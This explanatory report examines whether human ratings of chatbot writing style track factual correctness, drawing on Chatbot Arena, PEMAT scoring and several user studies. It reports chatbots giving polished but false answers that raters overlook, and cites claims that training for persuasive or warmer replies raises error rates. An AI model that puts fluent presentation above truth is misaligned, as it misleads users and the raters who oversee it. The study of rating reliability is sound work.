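# Do human ratings of AI writing style track factual correctness?

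## What raters score and how correctness is measured

Developers of large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, rely on people to judge the models' writing. Paid annotators score answers, doctors and dentists grade medical advice, and members of the public vote for whichever of two answers they prefer. Much of what they judge is style. A style rating is a person's score for how a text is written, not for whether its claims are true. Factual correctness is how well those claims agree with the facts, measured by something other than the rater's impression. A rater can judge style in the time it takes to read an answer, but checking facts takes longer and often needs an expert, so it would be useful if style ratings gave some information about correctness.

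We can't assume that style ratings track factual correctness. In an invented example, someone asks a chatbot how to stop a nosebleed and gets a clearly written answer with incorrect instructions: "Most nosebleeds start near the front of the nose. Tilt your head back and pinch the bony bridge for 10 minutes."

That answer is wrong, although its 21 words give a place, a time and clear instructions. Tilting the head back sends blood down the throat, and squeezing the bony bridge puts no pressure on the bleeding vessels. Standard first aid is to tilt the head forward and pinch the soft part of the nose. Changing three words ("forward" for "back", "soft part" for "bony bridge") corrects the answer. The corrected version is exactly as long, as specific and as easy to follow as the false one, so a rater who knows no first aid can't tell from the prose which is correct.

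### Concision, precision of wording and actionability

A concise answer says what is needed in few words, so a short answer isn't always concise. "Pinch it" is shorter than the nosebleed answer, but it leaves out where to pinch and for how long. A two-page reply to a hard tax question can be concise if every line bears on the question. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) also emphasizes relevance. Its annotators scored whether an answer stayed focused on the question without irrelevant content, which a word count cannot measure.

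Precision of wording means using specific terms, figures, names and dates instead of vague ones. "For 10 minutes" is more precise than "for a while". Factual precision, which uses the word in its statistical sense, is the share of a text's claims that are true. The nosebleed answer makes four checkable claims: most nosebleeds start near the front, the head should go back, the bony bridge is the place to press, and ten minutes is a sensible time. Two are true, so its factual precision is 50%. "Lean forward and squeeze your nose for a while" is worded less precisely, but its factual precision is 100%.

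Actionability is how clearly a text tells readers what to do next. The false nosebleed answer is highly actionable, while the true statement "Nosebleeds are more common in dry air" gives readers nothing to do.

### Scales, checklists and votes

The simplest way to collect a judgement is to ask for a number, usually from 1 to 5. For example, Spiliopoulou and colleagues at Amazon Web Services collected human scores to study how language models grade one another. They gave 596 prompts to nine models and had three trained annotators score each of the 5,364 answers on six qualities. Conciseness was scored separately from "logical correctness", which was rated on a 3-point scale and covered both whether the answer was factually accurate and whether it addressed the question. An accurate answer to the wrong question can therefore lose marks for correctness.

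All three annotators gave the same score 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged only 0.28. The two figures differ because the scores were lopsided. If nearly every answer gets top marks, raters will agree most of the time even if they aren't reading closely, and alpha corrects for that chance agreement. Scores that vary so little are also of little use for testing whether ratings track correctness.

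With a checklist, raters make a series of yes-or-no judgements instead of giving a single score. The most relevant one here is the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT), because medical researchers have applied it to chatbots' answers. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) commissioned it for assessing leaflets, brochures and videos. AHRQ's *What Is the PEMAT?* defines a text as understandable when people of diverse backgrounds and varying health literacy can process and explain its key messages, and as actionable when they can identify what they can do based on it.

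The version for printed material has 24 items, 17 for understandability and 7 for actionability. For understandability, raters judge, for example, whether the text makes its purpose evident, uses everyday language and the active voice, and has informative headers. For actionability, they check whether it includes at least one clear action, addresses the reader directly, and gives explicit steps. An item earns 1 point if the rater agrees with it and 0 if the rater disagrees. Some items can also be marked "not applicable", which excludes them from the calculation. The score is the percentage of possible points earned. In AHRQ's example, a text that meets 12 understandability items and fails 3 gets 80%.

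On the seven actionability items, the nosebleed answer earns 3 points because it names an action, addresses the reader and gives explicit steps. A strict rater would give it 0 on two more items because it has no checklist or other tool and no drawing of where to pinch. The remaining two items concern calculations and charts and do not apply, so the answer scores 3 out of 5, or 60%, the same as the corrected answer.

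None of the 24 items concerns truth. AHRQ acknowledges that a text could be very understandable and still contain inaccurate information, and it advises users to supplement the tool with other assessments. It also tells raters to ignore what they know about the subject and judge only what is on the page. A PEMAT score is therefore close to a pure style rating. If scores correlated with accuracy and raters had followed their instructions, the correlation would have to come from the texts themselves, because the raters were not looking for errors. The tool covers the three qualities unevenly. One item, on content that distracts from the purpose, comes close to measuring concision. No item rewards precise wording, and those that favour everyday language over medical terms may slightly discourage it.

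A preference vote is simpler than a scale or a checklist because the voter only chooses the better of two answers and need not give a reason. The largest public collection of such votes began as Chatbot Arena, a free website. A visitor types any question, two models answer side by side, and the visitor picks one or presses "tie" or "both are bad" (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The models' names appear only after the vote. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons because it is hard to get a large crowd of strangers to follow one grading rubric. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people.

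Without a rubric, a vote records which answer a visitor preferred, but not whether they preferred it because it was truer, shorter, friendlier or better laid out. A preference vote is therefore only partly a style rating, and how much of it reflects style is unknown.

Votes on which of two answers is better do offer some stability over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions never changed. "Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% of the total over the whole period, and their share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair. In the fourteen pairs that met often in both years, it rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. The share also rose among voters the study could follow over time, so the arrival of harsher voters does not explain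 the increase. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. Voters had come to expect more of an acceptable answer but still mostly agreed about which answer was better. Like a "both are bad" vote, a score from 1 to 5 is an absolute judgment, so it presumably drifts in the same way, and a 4 from 2023 may not mean the same thing as a 4 now.

### From votes to a ranking

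Votes on pairs have to become one number per model before anyone can rank the models. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each language model $m$ a strength $\xi_m$ and sets the probability that $m$ beats a rival $m'$ at

$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\xi_{m'} - \xi_m}}.$$

Two models of equal strength each win half the time. Only differences in strength matter, so Chiang and colleagues set one model's strength to zero and measure the others relative to it. They then choose the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Two models that were never paired can still be compared through the opponents they share.

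The site first used Elo ratings, the system from chess, which update after every game and give recent games more weight. LMSYS (2023), the research organisation that then ran the site, explained the switch to the Bradley–Terry model in a blog post also titled *Chatbot Arena*. A chess player improves or declines over the years, but a language model with fixed weights does not, so the order of the votes should not affect its rating. The Bradley–Terry model ignores that order, and it produced much steadier ratings. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss.

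Leaderboards still print the strengths on the chess scale, where the formula becomes

$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_{m'} - R_m)/400}}.$$

In one snapshot of the text leaderboard at Arena, the site's current name, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (on its "high" setting) scores 1506 and IBM's Granite 4.1 8B scores 1306. Claude Fable 5 is a frontier model, one of the most capable available at the time. Granite 4.1 8B is a small model. It has far fewer parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and is cheaper to run and usually less knowledgeable. With a 200-point gap, the frontier model should win with probability $1/(1 + 10^{-200/400})$, or about 76%. This calculation doesn't measure how often either model is right, because the gap could come from better facts, better prose, or a mix of the two.

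Arena tries to remove part of the influence of style from its vote-based rankings through style control, a statistical adjustment for measured formatting and length. The first version measured each answer's length and counted its headers, bold passages and lists. The formula includes the differences between the two answers on these features, each with a weight estimated from the votes, alongside the difference in the models' strength. Arena's *FAQ* lists the ease of adding such terms as one reason for using Bradley–Terry. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 the site used the same method on a new batch of votes to adjust for a bias towards the left-hand answer and another towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns of the conversation.

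The style terms adjust rating gaps for differences in length and layout, but not for differences in concision, precision of wording or actionability, which none of the four counts measures. Length comes closest, but it is not the same as concision. Arena could add a similar term for truth only if someone had first recorded which answers were true.

### Finding out whether an answer is true

That record has to come from a separate procedure. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) insist on a similar separation in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, their review of chatbots' stock phrases and flattery. Counting phrases measures the surface of the language, but finding out whether a model has endorsed something false requires comparing what it endorsed with what the situation warranted.

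The cleanest experimental method is to plant errors. The researcher takes a good answer, changes a fact and leaves the prose alone, as with the two nosebleed answers. If raters score both versions alike, they have missed the error, and style can't explain the result because it didn't vary. Spiliopoulou and colleagues used a similar method for quality control. They included answers deliberately altered to deserve low scores on particular qualities, and removed annotators who repeatedly failed to notice. The weakness of this method is that a model's own mistakes may be subtler than planted ones, or may come with a telltale change in the writing.

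When errors occur naturally, researchers often ask experts to judge correctness. An expert can check each answer against a list of required points written in advance, which leaves little room for general impressions, but more often experts give a score. Ispir, Aslan and Akay (2026), in *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses*, put 33 dental questions in Turkish to four chatbots and had three dentists grade the 132 answers for clinical accuracy from 1 to 5. They defined every point on the scale. A 1 means major errors that could lead to harm, a 3 means partly accurate with clinically relevant omissions, and a 5 means accurate, appropriate, sufficiently comprehensive and unlikely to mislead. The scale is designed to cover completeness and safety as well as truth, so an answer with no false sentences can lose points for what it leaves out. This is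 sensible for clinical use, but it means that a correlation between actionability and "clinical accuracy" could arise simply because fuller answers score well on both.

Claim-by-claim checking avoids this mixture. A person or a program splits the answer into single statements, compares each with a trusted source and reports the share that the source supports, which is the factual precision defined earlier. The method suits long answers, for which a single verdict would be crude. But it gives every claim equal weight. In the nosebleed answer, the harmless remark about where bleeding starts counts as much as the instruction to tilt the head the wrong way, and adding more true remarks about noses would raise the score without improving the advice.

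The easiest way to measure correctness is to ask questions with known answers, such as multiple-choice items, arithmetic problems, or programming tasks with tests that the code must pass. Anyone can repeat the measurement and get the same result. Chiang and colleagues note that these questions are not open-ended, that they can leak into the models' training data, and that for many complex tasks a definitive answer is hard or impossible to establish. Such tests are also poorly suited to studying style, because a model that answers a multiple-choice question with "C" has produced no prose to rate. Researchers who use them therefore tend to take style ratings from one set of answers and correctness from another, which limits what they can conclude.

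### What it means for ratings to track correctness

How severe that limit is depends on what "track" means, and it can mean at least three things. Suppose that answer $i$ from model $m$ has a style rating $s_{mi}$ and a correctness score $c_{mi}$. The first meaning is that models whose writing people rate higher are also more accurate on average. To measure this between-model correlation, one averages the ratings and the scores over each model's answers and compares the averages across models. The ratings and scores can come from different sets of questions. But each model supplies only one data point, so a study of four chatbots has just four, and almost any pattern can appear among four points by chance.

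The within-model correlation measures whether one model's better-written answers, as judged by raters, are also more often correct. Calculating it requires both a rating and a fact check for each answer. Someone reading a chatbot's reply needs this figure. A company choosing which chatbot to buy needs the between-model correlation, which measures whether models that write better are also more often correct. Neither figure can replace the other, and pooling answers from several models mixes the two.

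The remaining sense concerns the rater more than the texts. The test is to show raters a true and a false answer to the same question and count how often they pick the true one. With the two nosebleed answers, any score above the 50% expected from guessing must come from knowledge, since the writing offers no hint. If the false answer is better written, the test shows whether raters give more weight to correctness or to style.

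All of these measurements are vulnerable to the halo effect, in which one good impression raises a rater's scores on unrelated qualities. A reader who enjoys a crisp answer may rate it higher for accuracy without checking it. AHRQ doesn't use the term, but it tells raters not to let their verdict on one item influence the next. Such an instruction may help, but it is safer to have different people or different procedures score style and accuracy.

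In Ispir and colleagues' study, the same three dentists scored both actionability and clinical accuracy, and their scores show how hard a correlation between the two can be to interpret. The intraclass correlation, which has a maximum of 1, measures how far scores reflect differences between answers rather than disagreement between raters. For the average of the three dentists, it was 0.709 for actionability and only 0.486 for clinical accuracy. Noise this large can hide a real relation. By a standard formula, even if the underlying qualities were perfectly correlated, the highest correlation one could expect to observe between the two scores is $\sqrt{0.709 \times 0.486}$, or about 0.59. The formula assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent, which they are not if there is a halo effect, where a rater's impression of one quality influences the score for the other. An observed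 correlation of 0.4 could therefore reflect a strong relation weakened by rater disagreement, or a halo effect with no underlying relation.

No published study appears to combine ratings of concision, precise wording and actionability with verified correctness for both small and frontier models, so three views of how style relates to correctness remain possible. Good style may hide errors, because readers are less careful when an answer is crisp and specific. It may instead be evidence of correctness, because models are less likely to pad an answer or stay vague when they can answer correctly. Or each quality may correlate with accuracy to a different degree, and perhaps in a different direction.

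## The view that good style hides errors

On this view, readers are less likely to notice that an answer is wrong if it is crisp and specific. This argument holds only if readers take good writing as a sign of truth and language models write well whether or not they have the facts right. If both are true, a high style rating is not evidence of correctness, and good style may also inflate the accuracy scores given by raters who haven't checked the facts.

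### Why easy text feels true

Psychologists have tested the claim about readers for decades, mostly on single sentences. Processing fluency is their term for how easily the mind takes in information. Clear prose, legible print and repetition all increase it. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easier or harder to read against a white background. Participants judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones significantly more often. The colour was unrelated to whether a statement was true, so participants had apparently mistaken easy reading for a feeling that the statement was right.

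Other psychologists changed the wording instead. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Conjointly (?)*, Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh (2000) gave readers unfamiliar sayings that either rhymed or didn't, such as "Woes unite foes" and "Woes unite enemies". Readers judged the rhyming versions to be more accurate descriptions of human behaviour, but the effect shrank when they were told to distinguish the sayings' poetic qualities from their content. Jochim Hansen and Michaela Wänke (2010) tested something closer to precision of wording in *Truth From Language and Truth From Fit*. Their readers rated statements as more likely to be true when the language was concrete than when it was abstract, although the content was the same.

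Knowing the facts doesn't fully protect a reader. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, Lisa Fazio and colleagues (2015) showed people false statements twice, since repetition also makes a sentence easier to process. One example was that the pleated skirts Scots wear are called saris. Repetition made such statements seem truer even to people who knew the right answer, so a reader can know the relevant fact and still not use it.

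These findings concern trivia and proverbs, which are very different from a page of medical advice. They also apply unevenly to the three qualities. Concise and actionable text is probably easy to process. Precise wording could make text easier or harder to process, because a name or a date makes a claim concrete, while a technical term slows a lay reader down.

### Why good writing used to be a better clue

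Trusting easy-to-read text can be reasonable. In *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007), Christian Unkelbach trained participants on statements that were mostly false when easy to read and mostly true when hard to read. Afterwards, they judged easy-to-read statements to be less true. People seem to learn from experience how ease of reading relates to truth, and most people's experience has taught them that easy-to-read statements are more likely to be true.

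There is good reason to expect style to track correctness when the author is human. The knowledge that lets a nurse write "the soft part of the nose" instead of "your nose" also makes the instruction correct. Someone who is guessing tends to stay vague, or has to work at sounding specific.

Suppose that a share $\pi$ of answers is correct, that authors write a share $a$ of their correct answers well, and that they write a share $b$ of their wrong answers well. The chance that a well-written answer is correct is then

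$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{well written}) = \frac{a\pi}{a\pi + b(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct. If human authors write 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones well, 64 answers are well written, and 48 of those (75%) are correct. Good style is then evidence that an answer is correct. If a language model instead writes 95% of both kinds well, 95 answers are well written, and 57 of those (60%) are correct. Readers then can't use style to judge correctness, but they will still be inclined to trust well-written answers.

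$a$ and $b$ might be nearly equal for a model because it learns its manner of writing from an enormous range of text, and can use that manner on subjects where its factual information is limited. Vidotto (2026), in *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth*, attributes the problem partly to training objectives that favour plausible language over truth, and partly to later training that rewards helpful and persuasive replies. The philosopher P.D. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, examines the strategies that people use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources, and argues that chatbots present a new challenge to these strategies.

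Changing a model's manner can also make it less accurate. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports that models trained to sound warmer had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as giving medical advice and correcting conspiracy claims. Warmth isn't one of the three qualities in question here, but the result is evidence against the idea that a pleasant manner and factual accuracy always have the same source.

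### Tolkien fans and a curt chatbot

Communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands varied a chatbot's style and accuracy separately in *Users' Perception of Chatbot Language Fluency and Hallucination* (2026). In different versions of a conversation about *The Lord of the Rings*, the chatbot wrote either fluently or curtly, and in each style it was either right or wrong (a crossed design). Only people who had passed a quiz on the subject could take part, so ignorance is a less likely explanation when they didn't penalize errors.

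Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* reports that users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

That striking comparison uses only two of the four combinations, and quite different behaviour by readers could produce it. The following ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, are invented.

| What readers do | Curt, false | Fluent, false | Curt, true | Fluent, true |
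|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value truth and fluency equally | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Respond to neither | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Miss errors when the text is fluent | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5.5 |

In every row the fluent false answer ties with the curt true one. To tell the rows apart, one needs the truth gap, which is the rating of the true version minus the rating of the false version in the same style:

$$\Delta_{\text{style}} = r_{\text{true, style}} - r_{\text{false, style}}.$$

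Readers who value truth and fluency equally have a gap of 2 in both styles. They see that the fluent answer is wrong but still give it credit for the writing, so for them style outweighs errors. Style hides errors only if the gap is smaller for fluent text, as it is for the readers in the bottom row, whose gap falls from 2 to 0.5. If style only outweighs errors, a company can hold style constant and still learn from its raters which answers are true, but raters from whom style hides errors will do badly on the polished text that current models produce.

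The tie that Radboud University reports is compatible with all three rows. The psychology makes indifference to both unlikely, which leaves outweighing and hiding.

The result is also about eloquence, and a curt answer is in some ways more concise than an eloquent one. If anything, people overlooked the fluent chatbot's mistakes because it was less terse, so the result gives no reason to think that a high score for concision goes with hidden errors. The quiz makes the experiment a hard test but an unusual one, because most people ask a chatbot about things they don't know and are less likely than a Tolkien fan to catch a false answer in any style.

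*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which every answer was false. The researchers told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person submitted one prompt from a prepared set and got an incorrect reply, in either a more conversational or a less conversational manner. One absurd reply was that ginger works better than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the information more credible when the reply was more conversational.

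The experiment included no true answers, so we can't calculate a truth gap. The conversational manner might have made true answers more credible by the same amount, which would mean it made people more trusting in general but no worse at telling true from false. That would still be a serious problem for anyone who reads the ginger reply. Liao and Sundar also gave some participants a way to check the information. Trust fell only among those who clicked to verify, and an icon warning that the reply might be wrong did not lower trust on its own.

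### Wu and Aji's flawed answers

The best-known experiment supporting this view is older and used models that are now obsolete. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested how people and models judge answers with known flaws. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 answer each of 40 general questions, none of which needed special expertise, in twelve ways. They then checked the answers by hand and corrected any that did not follow instructions. Six versions were about 100 words long: one correct, one with a single minor factual error, one with about three minor errors, one with about three major errors, one with spelling mistakes and one with bad grammar. The other six repeated this set at about 50 words each.

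Wu and Aji compared every version with every other on every question, in both left-right orders, for a total of 5,280 comparisons. The crowd consisted of 377 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They chose the better answer or declared a tie, and had to wait at least 20 seconds before submitting. Twenty "experts" in English, who needed at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200 comparisons. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 1 also acted as judges. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, treating each version as a separate model. Eight of the twelve versions are enough to show the pattern.

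| Version of the answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Several major factual errors, short | 937 | 832 | 710 | 782 |
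| Spelling errors | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Grammatical errors | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

The crowd penalized major errors only slightly. It rated the correct answer 66 points above the one with major errors, which under the usual Elo formula means the correct answer should win about 59% of the time, counting ties as half a win. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points, nearly twice as much. The crowd even rated the full-length answer with major errors 55 points above the short correct one.

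These errors were obvious. In response to a question about dealing with stress, the version with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a supposed combination of flute-playing and yoga.

Wu and Aji conclude that judges rate answers with factual errors more favourably than short or ungrammatical ones. The crowd's ratings fit this fairly well for length, but their 10-point gap between major errors and bad grammar is too small to mean much. The experts' ratings don't fit it, since they put the answer with major errors 216 points below the ungrammatical one and 137 points below the short correct one. Each version appeared in as few as 28 of the experts' comparisons, so their smaller gaps are unreliable, but these two are large. The two models penalised bad grammar the most, and both rated the answer with major errors above the ungrammatical one.

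Wu and Aji also tested long and short answers with and without factual errors. Major errors lowered the crowd's ratings of long answers by 66 points and of short ones by 33. The drops were 270 and 197 for the experts, 621 and 386 for GPT-4, and 341 and 270 for Claude 1. All four sets of judges therefore distinguished correct answers from those with major errors at least as well when the answers were long. The results for minor errors were mixed. Extra length outweighed errors in the crowd's ratings, but there is no sign in these figures that it hid them.

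Wu and Aji never tested answers that combined factual errors with spelling or grammar mistakes, so we can't tell whether bad writing would have made the crowd raters more suspicious of the false answers.

The planted errors may also have changed the style. In the stress example, the correct answer recommends regular exercise and enough sleep. The version with minor errors recommends tennis, yoga or a marathon, ten hours of sleep, and meditation with a professional called John Zen. Invented names and wrong figures were the main kinds of minor error, and they make an answer more specific. Some of the tolerance for minor errors could therefore reflect a preference for specific wording. A false figure looks as informative as a true one to readers who don't check it. This fits the view that good style hides errors, but it also means that the paired answers differ in specificity as well as accuracy.

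Wu and Aji proposed replacing the single verdict with separate comparisons of accuracy, helpfulness and language, each with its own Elo rating. In a second trial that used this method, GPT-4's judgements improved significantly, especially on factual accuracy, but the crowd's did not. One plausible reason is that GPT-4 had already been detecting many of the errors but weighing them against length and detail. When Wu and Aji reviewed the reasons GPT-4 gave for its single verdicts, they sometimes found that it had detected the errors in a long answer and still chosen it over a short correct one. A separate accuracy scale prevents that trade-off, but it can't help a rater who never noticed the error.

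### Programmers and ChatGPT's answers

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2024), Samia Kabir, David Udo-Imeh and colleagues studied errors that ChatGPT made on its own, rather than errors planted by researchers. In 2023, they asked ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, and examined the replies by hand. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers and judged 77% to be verbose.

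Twelve programmers then compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and about three-quarters of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. They also overlooked the misinformation in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time. When they explained their choices, they mentioned that the answers were comprehensive, read well, and had a polite, textbook-like style. They usually caught obvious errors but tended to miss or underrate those they could find only by running the code or opening the documentation.

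This is closer to real use than a story about Floga, and these readers had relevant skills, but it is still a weak test of what caused the mistakes. ChatGPT's answers differed from the human ones in length, tone, completeness and accuracy all at once, and people's accounts of their own reasons are not always reliable. There were also only twelve readers, and in about two-thirds of cases they did not choose ChatGPT's answer.

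Fullness and polish seem to have won over Wu and Aji's crowd raters, the Tolkien fans and the programmers. None of the three experiments shows people overlooking an error because the answer was concise.

### Whether style causes the miss

Good style hides errors only if readers miss more of them in well-written text than in badly written text. Raters can miss errors for other reasons. Wu and Aji's crowd workers were doing small paid tasks, and some may have skimmed. People who skim will miss errors in badly written text too. Readers may also not know the relevant fact.

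One study, *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), suggests that inattention accounts for part of the problem. In it, 419 people recruited online judged genuine content and content with minor or major fabrications. Some of them first saw a warning about made-up material in AI text. Without any change to the prose, the warning lowered their accuracy ratings for the fabricated content but made no significant difference to their ratings for the genuine content. If readers had been unable to tell the two apart, the warning should have made them doubt both equally. They evidently had some ability to spot fabrications that they weren't using until prompted.

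Clearer writing isn't always more believable, either. Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023) had people rate texts by human authors and by models of the kind behind ChatGPT. Participants found the AI-generated texts clearer and more engaging, but rated both about equally credible and reported no difference in competence or trustworthiness. This suggests that the small effect of easy reading on belief, which psychologists measure with single sentences, can disappear in longer texts, where readers have more to judge. The study doesn't rule out such an effect, because other differences between the texts could have cancelled it.

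Tests with planted errors could underestimate or overestimate how often raters miss real ones. Three major errors in 100 words is a lot. If real errors are rarer, readers have less reason to be on guard and may miss a larger share of them. But if a model's writing turns vague or hedged where the model is likely to be wrong, raters have a clue to its real errors that they don't have with planted ones.

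Real errors can also be much harder to see than Floga. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes Halluhard, a test of 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming, each with two follow-ups. Its makers count two kinds of error separately: citations of sources that don't exist, and citations of real sources that don't support the claim. On the research questions, web search cut the first kind from 38.6% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the most capable models in early 2026, and the second from 83.9% to 29.5%. Someone who only checked that the cited paper exists would miss most of the remaining errors. A false detail with a real reference is about as precise as wording can get, and the only way to find the error is to open the source.

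That sort of mistake plausibly goes unnoticed, but style may not be the reason, because a clumsy sentence with the same citation would be just as hard to check.

### What a crossed design can settle

To test whether style is responsible, researchers need to combine good and bad writing with true and false content and assign the four versions to readers at random. Apart from chance, any difference in ratings between the well-written and badly written versions of the same content must then come from the writing. Good writing hides errors if it narrows the gap in ratings between true and false content, and only outweighs them if it raises ratings without narrowing that gap. To isolate the effect of concision, precise wording or actionability, researchers would also have to vary one of them at a time, because comparing "fluent" with "curt" writing changes several things at once.

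Even a well-run experiment of this kind can't establish how often good writing and errors occur together in chatbots' real answers, because the experimenters set that themselves. They give the true and false content the same styles, which makes $a$ equal to $b$ in the earlier notation, so judging by style can't help participants. It might help them with real answers. Suppose again that 60 of a model's 100 answers are correct, but it writes 95% of its correct answers and only 70% of its wrong ones well. A well-written answer then has a 67% chance of being correct. People who think style is evidence of correctness point to correlations like this in unaltered answers.

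## The view that good style is evidence of correctness

A model that can find the right answer to a question can usually explain it well too, because both tasks draw on the same knowledge. A writer needs to know which details matter to leave out the rest, and how the steps are ordered to present them in sequence. On this view, style and correctness have a common cause, so a style rating is evidence of correctness even if the rater hasn't checked any facts.

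Language models complicate this view because they can invent a figure or a list of steps as fluently as they can recall one. Better-written answers may still tend to be correct more often, but only if stronger models write better on average or a given model writes better on the questions it can answer than on those it can't.

### How strong a common cause would have to be

Suppose that ability correlates with style at $\lambda_s$ and with correctness at $\lambda_c$, and that nothing else connects the two. The correlation between style and correctness is then the product,

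$$r_{sc} = \lambda_s \lambda_c.$$

If both links are 0.7, which is strong, the correlation between style and correctness is 0.49. If scores follow a bell curve, a rater who picks the better-written of two answers will pick the more correct one about 66% of the time. If both links are 0.5, the correlation is 0.25 and the rater is right about 58% of the time. So even if style and correctness share a cause, style can be of little help in judging whether a single answer is correct.

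The argument is more plausible across models than within one. Larger models trained on more text tend to be more accurate and to write better, so style and correctness probably go together across models. A single model's ability varies only with the question, so its style is evidence of correctness only if its prose is worse on questions it can't answer correctly, and it may not be.

### 413 business questions

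The most direct evidence comes from *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well frontier models advise European executives. Forty-seven experts in finance, marketing, business and product management wrote 413 questions from cases they had worked on, each with a checklist of 5 to 10 things that a good answer would do. Six frontier models answered the questions without tools or extra context. Two experts in the relevant field then graded each answer independently, without knowing which model had written it. Grading all six answers to one question took about five hours.

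The experts scored five attributes from 1 to 5. "Communication" covers whether an answer leads to a recommendation, has a clear structure and is concise enough for an executive. "Actionability" covers whether its plans are concrete, realistic and in a sensible order, with specific values, dates and tools, so the score also reflects precise wording. "Domain" covers whether the facts, figures and frameworks are correct and suited to the field. The other two attributes are reasoning and localization (respect for local rules and customs). The experts also marked each checklist item as a hit, a partial hit or a miss, and ranked the six answers by preference.

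This is a rare case in which all three stylistic qualities were rated alongside the facts. Arnal and colleagues correlated each attribute with the average of the other four across all individual gradings. The correlation was 0.82 for actionability, 0.81 for domain, 0.75 for localization, 0.68 for reasoning and 0.63 for communication. The share of checklist items an answer met correlated at 0.69 with its overall score on the five attributes (the rubric score).

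At face value, these high correlations are what a common cause predicts. Answers with a concrete plan also tended to get good marks for their facts and logic. But the published figures don't include the correlation of domain with communication alone or with actionability alone. The 0.63 for communication is its correlation with a blend of facts, logic, local knowledge and actionability.

The checklist is also not fully independent of style. One question requires a one-page memo to the supervisory board of a German grocery chain that is considering a move into Italy. Its eight checklist items include quantifying Italy's contribution to revenue, breaking down capital spending by year, and giving a concrete action against each main risk. Several items directly reward precise wording or actionability. Under a strict reading, a memo with the wrong capital spending figures would still satisfy the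 item on capital spending. The checklist therefore measures whether an answer includes the required content more than whether its claims are true, and some of the 0.69 arises because the two instruments have overlapping criteria.

All five authors work for Sovrano AI, which selected the experts and paid them a monthly stipend. They argue that no automatic measure can replace human evaluation, and that argument is stronger if the experts are consistent. However, they published figures on how much the experts disagreed, which are the most useful numbers in the study for this report.

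### A very good model that wrote too much

GPT-5.5 is the main exception to the general pattern. It ranked second of the six models on both the checklist and the overall rubric, but the experts rated its communication relatively poorly. In an appendix on length, Arnal and colleagues attribute this to its "outlandishly extensive" answers. Across all the models, answer length barely correlated with the rubric score (0.09) or the checklist score (0.11). The researchers think even these small correlations are due to GPT-5.5, which was one of the best models and by far the wordiest.

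So a knowledgeable model can still be wordy, and how much a model writes seems to be partly a habit. This weakens the common-cause argument, at least for concision, because a wordy answer from GPT-5.5 was more likely to include the right content than a more concise one from a weaker model. It also counts against the idea that the experts' scores reflected only an overall impression, because the experts liked GPT-5.5's answers but still marked them down for communication.

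Another comparison in the study suggests that the same difference in rubric score doesn't always correspond to the same difference in checklist score. For 33 of the questions, the people who wrote them also wrote an ideal answer, which other experts graded blind alongside the models' answers. On those questions, Mistral Large scored 3.05 on the rubric and met 36.9% of the checklist, Claude Fable 5 scored 4.04 and met 54.8%, and the human answers scored 4.33 and met 94.9%. Fable 5 therefore scored almost a full point higher than Mistral Large on the rubric and met about 18 percentage points more of the checklist, while the human answers scored less than a third of a point higher than Fable 5 and met about 40 percentage points more.

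Fable 5's polish may have earned it a rubric score well above what its content deserved. But the experts who wrote the human answers had also written the checklists, so they were unlikely to miss the required points. Arnal and colleagues also required the experts to rewrite each question until Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper Anthropic model, met no more than 60% of its checklist on average. This favours questions on which competent-sounding answers leave something out, so the link between rubric and checklist scores may be stronger on ordinary questions.

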